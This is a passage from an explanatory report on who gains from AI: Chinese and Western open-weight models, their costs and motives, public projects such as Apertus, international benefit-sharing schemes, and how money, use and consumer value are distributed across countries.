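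Kimi K3 is free to download but expensive to run. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1,400 gigabytes of memory even when compressed to half a byte each, nearly 90 times as much as a typical laptop has. The model uses only about 4% of its parameters for each piece of text it produces, which greatly reduces computation, but the computer must still hold all of them in memory. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 needs about a quarter as much memory. Much smaller models can run on a laptop or phone, but they are less capable.

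Suppose a health ministry spends $600,000 on two servers that can hold Kimi K3, uses them for four years and spends $50,000 a year on electricity and staff. The service costs $200,000 a year, or 20 cents per person if a million people use it. A hospital with 2,000 patients would pay $100 per patient a year for the same service. Most small organisations would do better to pay a hosting company that runs the model for many customers.

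Those customers also benefit from competition. Any company with enough computers can host an open-weight model, within the terms of its licence, so no host can charge much more than its costs for long. If a comparable model had been free to download when the translation app's only competitor closed, a local firm could have set up a rival service and kept the price down.

Zhou says the three Chinese models, when used through their developers' own services, cost much less than comparable closed American models, in some cases less than a tenth as much. At a tenth of the price, a school with $1,000 to spend could ask ten times as many questions.

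People can also adapt the weights. A university in Dar es Salaam could train a model further on Swahili medical records without sending the records abroad, and publish the improved version for clinics elsewhere. By spring 2026, developers had made more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). Many of these are probably minor variations that few people use, but closed models allow much less adaptation.

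Open-weight models are a public good, but their benefits reach people unevenly. *Qiushi* cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87% of large models and 91% of venture capital for AI. It also notes that many developing countries lack the necessary networks, computing power and data in their own languages. Free weights remove the cost of training a model, but not these shortages.

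### Who uses Chinese models abroad

Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, more than American models, according to a report the platform published in spring 2026. Global Times, the state-run Chinese newspaper that cites this figure, has reason to choose flattering ones, but the figure comes from an American company. Downloads don't measure the number of users, because one engineer's software may fetch the same model hundreds of times, while a hosting company can download it once and serve a million customers. The figure also doesn't show how many users live in poorer countries.

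Some of the best-documented users are American companies. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good enough. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Some of the gains from China's open-weight models therefore go to shareholders and customers in the United States, the other leading state in AI.

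The chairs regard this as a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models instead. By September, nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies had already publicly opposed possible restrictions, according to Global Times. The chairs will lose their posts when Democrats take the House in January 2027, though members of both parties may share their concerns.

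A ban limited to defence systems and power grids would be easy to justify. A general ban would cost American start-ups money but have little effect on users elsewhere, who could still download the models unless the United States also pressured the platforms that host them.

### Why companies give their models away

Companies that give away an expensive product usually expect to gain in some other way. Five explanations are common, and each leads to a different prediction.

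| Explanation | What to expect if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| Market share | A company keeps its best model closed once it has enough paying customers |
| Chip shortage | It does so once it has enough chips to serve those customers itself |
| State encouragement | Many companies close their models together when official guidance changes |
| Influence abroad | The state pays to spread the models in countries it wants as partners, even at a loss |
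| Conviction | A company keeps publishing when this costs it money and the state is indifferent |

A company that is behind has a strong motive to release open-weight models, because they can help it gain market share. Few foreign banks would pay an unfamiliar Chinese start-up for a closed model, but their engineers might try a free one. Some banks would later pay for the developer's hosted service or technical support. Free models also make it harder for the leaders to charge high prices.

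The chip explanation is that Chinese companies struggle to buy the chips needed to serve foreign customers, whereas people who download a model use their own. In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, called the "insufficient supply of computing power and chips" a bottleneck, Dawn reported in *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*. In the same speech, he offered to share open-source AI with developing countries.

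Chinese leaders encourage open release. Xi praised open source in his speech, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 to coincide with the conference. The World Internet Conference (2026), a Chinese-led forum, presents open models as low-cost technical support for the world. Open release appeals to the state partly because it could bring influence. Schaefer describes a "once-in-a-generation opportunity to cultivate global dependency" on Chinese technology. That may explain why Beijing approves, but companies still need their own reasons to give up revenue by releasing their models openly.

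There is also some evidence that conviction motivates open releases. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that he saw open source as more a matter of culture than of business. He also said that it helped attract talented people, which benefits the company.

Chinese companies differ in which models they give away. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu released leading models with open weights in 2026. Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, gave away many smaller Qwen models but offered Qwen3-Max, its most capable model when it came out in September 2025, only as a service. State encouragement alone does not easily explain this difference, since all four companies answer to the same government. The market share explanation fits better, because the company with more customers had more to lose by giving away its best model.

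The behaviour of Western companies supports this reading. Meta has plenty of chips and no need to please Chinese officials, yet it released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026. France's Mistral also releases large open-weight models. Neither company leads the field, so the main commercial reason for releasing open weights is probably to gain market share. The chip shortage and official approval make that choice easier in China.

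China's offer of AI for all countries will face a clearer test if a Chinese company builds the best model in the world. The company could then charge foreign customers high prices, and would lose some of that revenue by publishing the weights. Schaefer writes that the rising cost of frontier training and the greater danger of releasing more powerful models already favour closed models. Arcesati mentions media reports that China may restrict foreign access to its open models, either for safety or to keep valuable know-how at home. If the restrictions covered only the models that rivals most wanted, keeping know-how at home would be the more likely reason.

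### Costs to the people who use them

Chinese open-weight models can bring censorship to the countries that use them. A pupil in Nairobi who asks one about the Tiananmen Square massacre may get a refusal or the Communist Party's version of events. Because the weights are open, others can correct this. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer such questions. But a subtle slant is harder to find and remove than a refusal, and few schools could do the work themselves. Taiwan is building its own model from local government data and languages to reduce its dependence on Chinese models. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina doubts that Beijing would support that effort, even though it calls for respect for other cultures.

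People who raise security objections often confuse a Chinese company's app with a copy of its model. A hospital that uses the app may send patients' details to computers in China, where the authorities could demand them. If the hospital runs its own copy of the model on a secure network, the developer receives none of this data. A Brazilian hospital can also rent the model from a local host, but it must then trust that host.

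Keeping data at home doesn't protect users from flaws in the model itself. The American security firm CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 wrote insecure code more often when a request mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. It wrote seriously vulnerable code in 19% of baseline tests and in about 27% when asked for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this might be a side effect of training the model to follow the party line, and didn't conclude that anyone had planned it. Either way, a programmer would have no reason to expect it. Users can reduce the risk by testing the code, as they should with American models.

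Openness also helps criminals, whichever country a model comes from. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't ban them or force them to install a fix. *Qiushi* itself blames criminals with open-source tools for mass-producing fake content in 2026. It also reports that one flaw in a widely used open-source model harmed companies in dozens of countries. Part of the harm falls on people who never chose to use these models.

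Dependence is a milder problem with open weights than with closed models, because existing copies of Kimi would keep working even if Beijing banned its export. But AI advances so quickly that a two-year-old copy might be far behind, and a country that had trained all its engineers on Chinese software would find it hard to switch. Beijing could therefore still use the promise of new versions as leverage.

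### American and European alternatives

The best protection against that leverage is a choice of suppliers, which widened in late 2026. Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 model in October, according to The Next Web. On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, which it promotes as an American alternative to Chinese models. In Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of the tasks at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). A newer Moonshot model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, beat Ergo on two other coding tests.

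American companies and officials have much the same mixture of motives as Chinese ones. Amazon sells the computing power that people need to run open models, and the White House sees "geostrategic value" in their spread. A clinic can still benefit from Ergo despite these motives. Competition between the two countries has so far helped outsiders in this part of the market, because both sides think they can win users by giving models away. A health ministry that designs its software to work with a Chinese, American or French model can take advantage of free models while they last, and can switch if one supplier stops offering them.

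## Public developers and international schemes for sharing AI

A health ministry could also choose a model from a developer that isn't trying to win a market. Two public universities in Switzerland, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the Apertus models with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released the first version in September 2025. The developers have no shareholders, and anyone may use the models, even commercially, without paying them. Imanol Schlag, the technical lead, described Apertus as "built for the public good" in EPFL AI Center's *Apertus*.

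### Apertus and its limits

Most developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters and little else. The Apertus team also published its training code, its data preparation scripts, copies of the model from partway through training, and its tests, according to *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025). Researchers can therefore check what data the model was trained on, and a laboratory with enough computers could repeat the training.

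The Apertus team used only openly available data. It left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, including older copies of their pages that were still available. Website owners therefore had some say in whether their work was used, but were not paid for it. The team also used a training method called Goldfish, which skips some of the words in each passage so that the model doesn't learn to recite it.

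The training text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English. But training on a language doesn't necessarily make a model very useful to the people who speak it. The second stage of training, which teaches the model to follow instructions, covered only 149 languages.

Apertus is much easier to run than the leading Chinese open-weight models. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters, which take up 35 gigabytes at half a byte each, a fortieth of what Kimi K3 needs. A version with 8 billion parameters can run on an ordinary laptop.

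It is also much less capable. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss AI company that uses Apertus, says in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) that the first version was around two years behind the best American models at release. Size explains only part of the gap, because the Apertus team's own tests put the 70-billion-parameter model well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning.

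Version 1.5 of Apertus can also work with images and audio (Swiss IT Magazine, *Apertus 1.5*, July 2026). Liip, a Zurich agency, tested it in a service that answers residents' questions about the city. Version 1.5 gave more useful answers than the first version but still lagged behind commercial models, especially in keeping to its sources. Liip hasn't yet used Apertus for clients.

Apertus is better suited to translation. The Swiss canton of Ticino uses it to translate official documents, and the canton's migration office benefits most because it handles personal papers in many languages and is restricted in where it can send them. In Singapore, a public programme adapted the model for Southeast Asian languages. Ibrahim reports more than 4 million downloads of Apertus, but the project's community lead knew of only about 70 deployments and just over 100 adapted versions. By comparison, developers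 have made more than 113,000 versions of Alibaba's Qwen.

These results are less surprising given the budget. The ETH Board, which oversees the two universities, gave the wider Swiss AI Initiative 20 million Swiss francs for 2025 to 2028, according to its *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. That is roughly $25 million, or about three hours of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The initiative also received more than 10 million hours of computing on AI chips, according to EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative*. That computing would be worth $20 million at a rental price of $2 an hour, and it had to support other models too. Google spent $191 million on computing to train its 2023 model Gemini Ultra, according to Dennis, Manning and colleagues' *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025).

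EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) quotes Schlag as saying the project is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". That is realistic, but it means anyone who needs the best available model must still get it from a company.

The Swiss also have a national aim. In September 2026 the Swiss company Proton added Apertus to its AI assistant, and users can now choose to send feedback to the researchers (Anchisi, 2026, *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant*). Proton's head of AI said Europeans shouldn't spend the next decade "relying on other countries" for AI. This kind of independence is easier to reconcile with broad benefit than national competitiveness is, because Ticino can stop depending on foreign translation software without any other country falling behind, and Singapore can use the same model.

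People abroad cannot make Switzerland keep paying for new versions, but they can keep the existing ones and everything they would need to improve them.

The Allen Institute for AI, a private nonprofit in Seattle, does similar work. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set it up in 2014, and it publishes the weights, data and code of its Olmo models. Heise's *Apertus tested* counts Apertus and Olmo among the few models whose developers publish everything. A private donor can decide to help the whole world without persuading voters, but can also stop more easily than a public university.

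The institute also relies on outside funding. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation committed $75 million to the institute's open models for science, and the chip company Nvidia committed $77 million. The foundation presented its grant as a way to secure American leadership, and Nvidia gains when more people train models.

### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union is spending far more public money on AI than Switzerland, and for a narrower purpose. On 30 July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres for training and running advanced models. The EU and national governments will contribute up to €10 billion and expect at least €20 billion from private investors, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026). The public share is more than 400 times the ETH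 Board's grant.

EuroHPC JU, the EU body running the competition, lists its aims as "technological leadership, resilience and strategic autonomy" in *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Start-ups, larger companies, universities and public authorities in Europe would use the centres. The EU relies on other countries for more than 80% of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026). European officials have good reason to worry about this reliance after Washington's 18-day ban on foreign users of Anthropic's models.

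Private groups will build and run the gigafactories with some public money, and public bodies will buy computing time from them. Before the July call, Lockwood noted that private investors would supply 66% of the capital and pay all the running costs. He thought the plan looked like "a public subsidy for private enterprise". Governments may still get good value if they buy the computing time cheaply, but the owners will keep the profits from selling the rest.

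No one has started building under the scheme yet. The EU extended the deadline for bids in November, and EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now gives closing dates of 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027.

A European university could eventually use a gigafactory to train a much better successor to Apertus and publish it for everyone. The EU could also reserve some computing time for developers in poorer countries. If it spent 1% of the public money this way, those developers would get computing time worth €100 million, nearly five times the ETH Board's grant. The stated aims neither require this nor rule it out.

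### Three things to share

Reserving computing time for poorer countries would be a form of benefit sharing, which means deliberate efforts to extend AI's gains to other countries. Dennis and colleagues distinguish between sharing the resources for developing AI, sharing access to finished models, and sharing money.

The resources that could be shared include computing power, data, training methods and skilled people. Governments could create a common pool of computing power, much as they jointly fund particle physics at the European laboratory CERN, or pay the cloud bills of developers in poor countries. This is expensive because AI chips are scarce. Taking chips away from leading developers could also delay discoveries that would have helped the recipients. Computing power is also of little use without engineers, who may move abroad. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2022 figure that only about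 a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there.

Someone could also use shared resources to train a model for cyberattacks or designing biological weapons. A cloud provider can reduce that risk by watching for suspicious training runs and stopping them, which it couldn't do if it had given the chips away. But recipients may not want a foreign company watching their work.

Giving people access to finished models saves them the cost of building their own. In January 2025 a standard paid ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, at least a fifth of average income in the poorest countries. Companies could charge less there, as Netflix does. A company loses nothing by offering a discount to customers who wouldn't have paid full price, as long as the lower price covers the cost of serving them. It loses money if people in rich countries disguise their location to get the discount.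 OpenAI has since begun to vary its prices by country. In August 2025 it introduced a cheaper subscription in India for 399 rupees a month, about $4.50, and in January 2026 it launched the same subscription in the United States for $8.

Even a discounted price would be too high for many people, so a government or charity would have to pay the difference. Wider access also gives criminals more opportunities, especially if they can download a model's weights.

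Money is the most flexible thing to share, because a country can spend it on nurses if it needs them more than it needs AI. Rich countries could tax AI companies and increase their aid budgets, or jointly buy shares in the companies and send the dividends abroad. A windfall clause would raise money directly from the companies. None of these schemes would directly spread dangerous technology, but a corrupt government could keep the money, and the recipients would have no say in how companies build AI.

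The cost is also very visible to voters. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income.

### Three reasons to share

Suppose a rich country pays for a data centre in Nairobi. If it wants Kenya's economy to grow, it should install the chips and models that are the best value for Kenyan firms and clinics, wherever they come from. If it wants to support technological self-determination, meaning a country's ability to develop, use and regulate technology for itself, it should let Kenyans run the centre and train models that compete with the donor's. A donor seeking geopolitical advantage would want its own companies to supply the equipment. It might also expect Kenya to refuse a rival's equipment or to support the donor at the UN.

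Dennis and colleagues find all three motives behind calls for benefit sharing. The geopolitical motive ties sharing to national competitiveness. A donor with this motive will tend to favour countries that its rival is courting, whether or not they are the poorest. The American export programme and China's offers to developing countries may both do this. The donor will also withhold anything that could help the recipient catch up, and it may lose interest in a country such as Kenya if its rival does.

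This motive is likely to limit sharing most when AI is most powerful. Leading states are already reluctant to share advanced chips, and they would presumably be more reluctant to share a model that could decide a war, though the same model might also do the most for medicine.

But some geopolitical reasons for sharing don't involve competition. The United States gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in orbit, because a collision would endanger everyone's satellites. A leading state could likewise give away AI that detects epidemics or repairs insecure software. This would protect its own citizens, and the state would have no reason to exclude its rivals' citizens.

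### Access in return for a safety agreement

A leading state could also use AI's benefits to persuade other countries to accept safety rules. Dennis and colleagues discuss a proposal modelled on Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower announced in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology while limiting its military use. Countries that joined an AI version would get access to models and computing power in return for following common safety standards and keeping the most dangerous models from non-members.

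A middle-income country might have an AI programme worth $150 million a year after costs. A leading state offers it access worth $300 million a year if it gives up the programme and accepts inspections that cost $20 million. Joining would leave the country with $280 million, so it should accept.

If the leading state later cut the country off, the country would have neither its own programme nor foreign AI, and it might still be paying for inspections. Joining would be the better choice on average if the chance of losing access in any given year were below about 43%. A government that couldn't tolerate losing AI for even one year might refuse to join at a much lower risk.

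A poor country with no AI programme would have nothing to give up, so it would gain from any offer worth more than the $20 million cost of inspections. A leading state that wanted to buy safety as cheaply as possible would offer the first country just over $170 million and the poor country just over $20 million. It would therefore be paying countries for the risks they could create and giving least to those that need help most. The members could correct this by sharing the benefits according to population or poverty, but the leading state would then have to pay for more than safety.

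The nuclear precedent shows risks for both sides of a sharing agreement. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. A country sharing AI could keep more control by running the models on its own servers. But countries without nuclear weapons have increasingly resented the lasting inequality under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and countries that had permanently given up frontier AI could come to feel the same.

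### What governments have set up

The United Nations has created two bodies that give poorer countries a voice. In August 2025 the General Assembly established a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise research on AI's risks and opportunities, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments and others can discuss them. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. It scheduled the dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

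Many countries had no such voice before. A UN advisory body found that 118 countries had taken part in none of seven major international initiatives on AI governance, while the seven large democracies of the G7 had taken part in all of them. But the panel can't make rules, and neither body has chips or models to distribute.

In February 2026, India hosted the AI summit in New Delhi, the first in the series held in a developing country. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration supporting wider access to AI. Its commitments are voluntary. The largest sums that companies announced there were commercial investments in India, such as the $110 billion that the Indian conglomerate Reliance plans to spend over seven years. These investments could help many Indians, but they are not set aside for other developing countries.

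António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called at the summit for a $3 billion global fund to build basic AI capacity in developing countries. The table compares it with earlier schemes.

| Scheme | Amount | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| UN global fund on AI (2026) | $3 billion | A target |
| Current AI, a partnership launched at the Paris summit (2025) | $400 million | Initial commitments from governments, foundations and companies |
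| US-led Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI (2024) | $100 million | A pledge |
| AI programme for Africa by Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners (2023) | $100 million | A pledge |
| US Export-Import Bank support for buying American AI (January 2020 to September 2023) | Almost $8 million | Financing the bank approved |

Donors announce pledges much more readily than payments, so it is hard to know how much money has reached anyone. The Export-Import Bank's figure is the closest to money spent, and that money is meant to help foreign customers buy American products. The other three pledges total $600 million, or about 9 cents for each person in low- and middle-income countries. Some of that would go to rich countries, because Current AI supports public-interest AI everywhere. By comparison, the OpenAI Foundation approved $1 billion in grants in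 eight months.

### Dependence or delay

Critics of benefit sharing worry that it makes poorer countries dependent on the donors. A leading state could wait until a country's clinics and tax offices relied on a donated model, then threaten to withdraw it unless the country changed its foreign policy. It could also require recipients to use only its companies' cloud services. Dennis and colleagues take seriously the possibility that a leading state could restrict sales of a technology that would have spread anyway, then offer to relax the restriction as a favour.

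Defenders can reply that refusing help usually means getting AI later. A country that buys AI from a foreign company also depends on foreigners, and it has less money for other things. This reply is weaker where the market would soon have supplied the same thing. Leading chatbots are already available in most countries, and prices have been falling quickly. The reply is stronger where people can't use what the market offers, as in sub-Saharan Africa, where only 37% of people were online in 2023.

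How much a country benefits from a donated AI system depends heavily on what it gives up when it accepts one. Suppose its clinics find 10,000 cases of tuberculosis a year, and the system would help them find 2,000 more. If the donor withdraws the system after four years, the clinics will have found 8,000 extra cases and can go back to their old methods. But if the health ministry has dismissed the technicians who used those methods, the clinics may find no cases in the fifth year. They would then have found 2,000 fewer cases over the five years than if the country had refused the system.

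The ministry should therefore accept the system and keep its technicians, at least until it has a second supplier or its own copy of the model. Donors can help by giving things that recipients can use without the donor's continued support. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with internet connections and with specialised applications for health care and farming, which carry little risk of misuse. A new fibre-optic cable, for example, would let a Kenyan clinic use models from any country.

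## Who has received the gains from AI so far

The people who earn money from AI, the people who use it and the people whose lives it improves can be different. A Kenyan clinic that uses a foreign model may find more cases of tuberculosis even if all the money it pays goes abroad. The claim that the gains go mainly to shareholders and to citizens of the leading states could therefore be true of one kind of gain and false of another.

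Claims that rich countries would gain the most from AI are older than most of the evidence. Gruver-Barr and LaForge (2023), in *Minding the AI Power Gap*, wrote that rich countries were "poised to accrue the greatest benefits from AI". They cited a McKinsey Global Institute projection that rich countries could gain up to five times as much as developing ones by 2030. McKinsey estimated in 2018 that the leading countries could gain 20% to 25% and developing ones 5% to 15%, so the leading countries' gain could be anywhere from 1.3 to 5 times as large.

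### Who gets the money

The largest profits so far have gone to companies that supply AI developers. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, made a net profit of about $120 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2026. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures those chips, made about $55 billion in 2025, though it also makes phone and computer chips. Anthropic, an AI developer, made an operating loss even in the quarter when its revenue reached $17 billion.

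Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, have also grown quickly. The Irish Times' *Microsoft signs $130bn in data centre leases as it races to* (2026) reports that revenue in Microsoft's main cloud division rose 32% to $39.3 billion. Some of that revenue comes from ordinary business computing, so it's hard to tell how much AI contributed.

Some of these companies' shareholders live outside the leading states. Rosenthal and Burke estimated in *Who's Left to Tax?* (2020) that foreigners owned about 40% of American corporate stock in 2019, and American retirement plans about 30%. Their figure for foreigners includes foreign companies' stakes in their American subsidiaries, so the foreign share of listed AI companies is probably lower.

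The Norwegian government's pension fund, which invests the country's oil revenue, owned about 1.3% of Nvidia at the end of 2025, a stake worth roughly $60 billion, or more than $10,000 for every Norwegian. OpenAI's proposed gift of a 5% stake would be worth $125 to each American.

Other foreign savers own parts of AI developers. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, co-led a funding round in February 2026 that valued Anthropic at $380 billion. Nine months later, its stock market listing valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. Naspers, a South African company, owns nearly a quarter of the Chinese technology company Tencent through a subsidiary. The manager of South African public employees' pensions is one of Naspers's largest shareholders, so those pensions may depend a little on the success of Chinese AI.

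Many citizens of the leading states own almost no shares. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest tenth of American households hold roughly 90% of household-owned shares, and the poorest half hold about 1%. An ordinary Norwegian probably has a larger stake in Nvidia, through the Norwegian government's investments, than most American households do.

Pay within the industry is at least as unequal. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. A few years earlier, workers in Kenya employed through an outsourcing company took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and abuse for OpenAI, according to a 2023 investigation by Time. At 2,000 hours a year, the higher rate comes to $4,000.

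AI has had much less effect on most other people's wages. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) describes a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which found that workers adopted chatbots quickly but their earnings and hours hardly changed. In surveys across the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, most firms reported no measurable effect on productivity or employment.

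Tax revenue goes mainly to the countries where companies book their profits. Kenya claims a share by treating a tenth of a foreign digital company's sales there as profit and taxing that at 30%, so it would collect $3,000 if Kenyan hospitals paid an American company $100,000 for AI. But larger countries can pressure smaller ones to drop such taxes. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

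Computing power is even more concentrated than the shares. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in their database of large AI systems and China had 15%. Companies owned about 80% of the performance in the database. The database covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese companies may be more secretive about their systems, so the true split could be different. People in other countries can also benefit from these chips, since a data centre in Virginia can serve a user in Nairobi, but that user depends on the owner's prices and on American export rules.

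Shareholders have clearly gained from AI so far, though most of their gains are on paper and depend on share prices holding and AI companies making large profits later. Only some citizens of the leading states have shared in these gains. A minority of Americans have become much richer, as have investors in other wealthy countries. Most Americans have received little as owners, and most people in poor countries have received almost nothing.

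### Who uses AI

Use of AI is spread much more widely than ownership. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product (one that produces text, images or other content) in a given period. It bases the estimate on anonymised data from its own software, adjusted for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices (*Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights*, 2026).

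The table combines that report's figures with 2025 figures from an earlier report by Microsoft (2026) and the latest figures from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The "Global North" is roughly the richer countries.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
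| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between the North and the South has widened in percentage points, which is what accounts of these figures usually stress. The ratio has barely changed, however, because use has grown by about a quarter in both since the first half of 2025.

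Microsoft's averages imply that about four-fifths of the world's working-age people and around two-thirds of AI users live in the South. For the South to have that many working-age people, Microsoft's definition must include China.

The countries that build the best models are not the ones that use AI most. In the second quarter of 2026, the rate of AI use was 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates and 64.3% in Singapore, while Thailand's was 13.4%, according to a September 2026 report on the Thai news site RYT9. The United States came 21st with 33%. If China's rate is close to the average for the Global South, the United States and China together have about 23% of the world's AI users, roughly the same as their share of the world's working-age population.

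Microsoft may be badly undercounting users in China, though. The Chinese government's internet information centre counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, more than three times what the Southern average would imply. Many Chinese people use AI through phone apps, which Microsoft could easily miss because it relies on data from its own software. If the Chinese figure is right, the leading states have more than 40% of the world's users. The two counts aren't fully comparable, because the Chinese one includes people outside Microsoft's age range.

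Anthropic's usage index divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country that uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population scores 1. In February 2026, Australia scored 4.1 and ranked seventh, behind Singapore, Israel, Luxembourg, Switzerland, the United States and Canada, according to Anthropic's research on Australia. Anthropic's *Economic Index* reported that India scored about 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2 in September 2025.

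The United States ranks fifth on Anthropic's index and 21st on Microsoft's, mainly because they count different things. Microsoft gives the same weight to someone who asked a chatbot one question in three months as to an engineer who uses one all day. Anthropic counts conversations, so heavy users affect its results more. AI has reached some people in most countries, but the people who rely on it for much of their work are more concentrated in rich countries.

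Anthropic (2026) found that Claude use became slightly more concentrated among countries between November 2025 and February 2026. The top 20 countries' share of the sum of all countries' per-person use rose from 45% to 48%. Within the United States, however, the states that used Claude least were catching up. People who had used Claude for at least six months had more successful conversations than newer users, even when doing the same kinds of task. Anthropic suggests that they may have learned by doing, but people who found Claude unhelpful had presumably stopped using it, which could also explain the difference. If practice does make people better at using AI, countries that start late could take longer to benefit.

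The index covers only Anthropic's products. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, and Claude is especially popular with programmers. Coding made up more than half of Claude use in India in 2025, compared with about a third worldwide. Anthropic also acknowledged in its June 2026 report that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because many now give long tasks to agents. Neither company can properly count people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

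These figures support the claim that the gains in use go mainly to citizens of the leading states only if the Chinese count is right and Microsoft's is far too low. There is much stronger evidence that AI use, especially heavy use, is concentrated in rich countries. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025), nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI.

### What the use is worth

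Chatbot uses vary widely in value, from settling an argument about football to possibly saving a life. Economists usually try to measure this value through consumer surplus, the most a user would pay minus the price. If a student would pay up to $12 a month for a chatbot that costs $8, her surplus is $4. If her brother uses the free version and would pay up to $3 for it, his surplus is $3.

Prices don't show how much people value a free product, so researchers ask how much money they would want to give it up. *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), by Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, reports that Americans who used generative AI wanted an average of $98 to go without it for a month. Multiplied by 82 million users and 12 months, that comes to about $97 billion for 2024. The main AI companies' revenue from these products in the United States was about $7 billion,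 so users' surplus was about 14 times what they paid. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that the annual value to American consumers had reached $172 billion by early 2026.

This is good evidence that shareholders haven't taken most of the gains from consumer AI. But investors who cover the companies' losses may be funding part of users' surplus, and prices could rise when those investors want a return.

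These estimates also cover only Americans. Extending the method to other countries would be difficult, because people's answers depend on their income. A farmer in Malawi might accept $5 to give up a chatbot for a month, even if it helped her more than it helped an American who wanted $98.

### How much innovators usually keep

The economist William Nordhaus made the best-known estimate of how innovators and everyone else divide the value of new technology. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), he studied American nonfarm businesses between 1948 and 2001, comparing productivity gains with changes in profits and prices. He concluded that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations. Most of the rest went to consumers as lower prices.

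The share is so small partly because competitors copy innovations. Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 7% of the gains at first, and that this extra profit then shrinks by about a fifth each year. Suppose a new process saves the economy $100 million a year. The inventor earns $7 million in the first year and $5.6 million in the second. After 20 years the inventor has earned about $35 million, or about 1.7% of the economy's $2 billion gain. Unlike Nordhaus's estimate, this calculation does not discount later years.

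AI models might be even easier to match than most inventions, since rivals are often only months behind and some give their weights away. But computing power is harder to copy. Every answer from a model uses chips, and Nvidia, which designs most of them, can charge a great deal. Its profit of $120 billion was more than the estimated surplus American consumers got from AI in 2024, although Nvidia sells to the whole world and the two figures cover different years.

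AI may also replace workers more completely than earlier inventions did. If an employer replaces a clerk who earned $50,000 a year with an AI service that costs $10,000, the employer gains $40,000 a year until competition forces it to lower its prices. If competition is weak, shareholders keep most of the gain. The clerk may lose more than any customer gains. Research by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, summarised by Ruan, found that automation can increase wealth inequality by giving owners of capital a larger share of the gains.

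Even if AI followed the historical pattern, Nordhaus's result would not show how much foreigners would gain. He studied the American economy, where most of the people who benefited from lower prices were presumably American.

### The value of time saved

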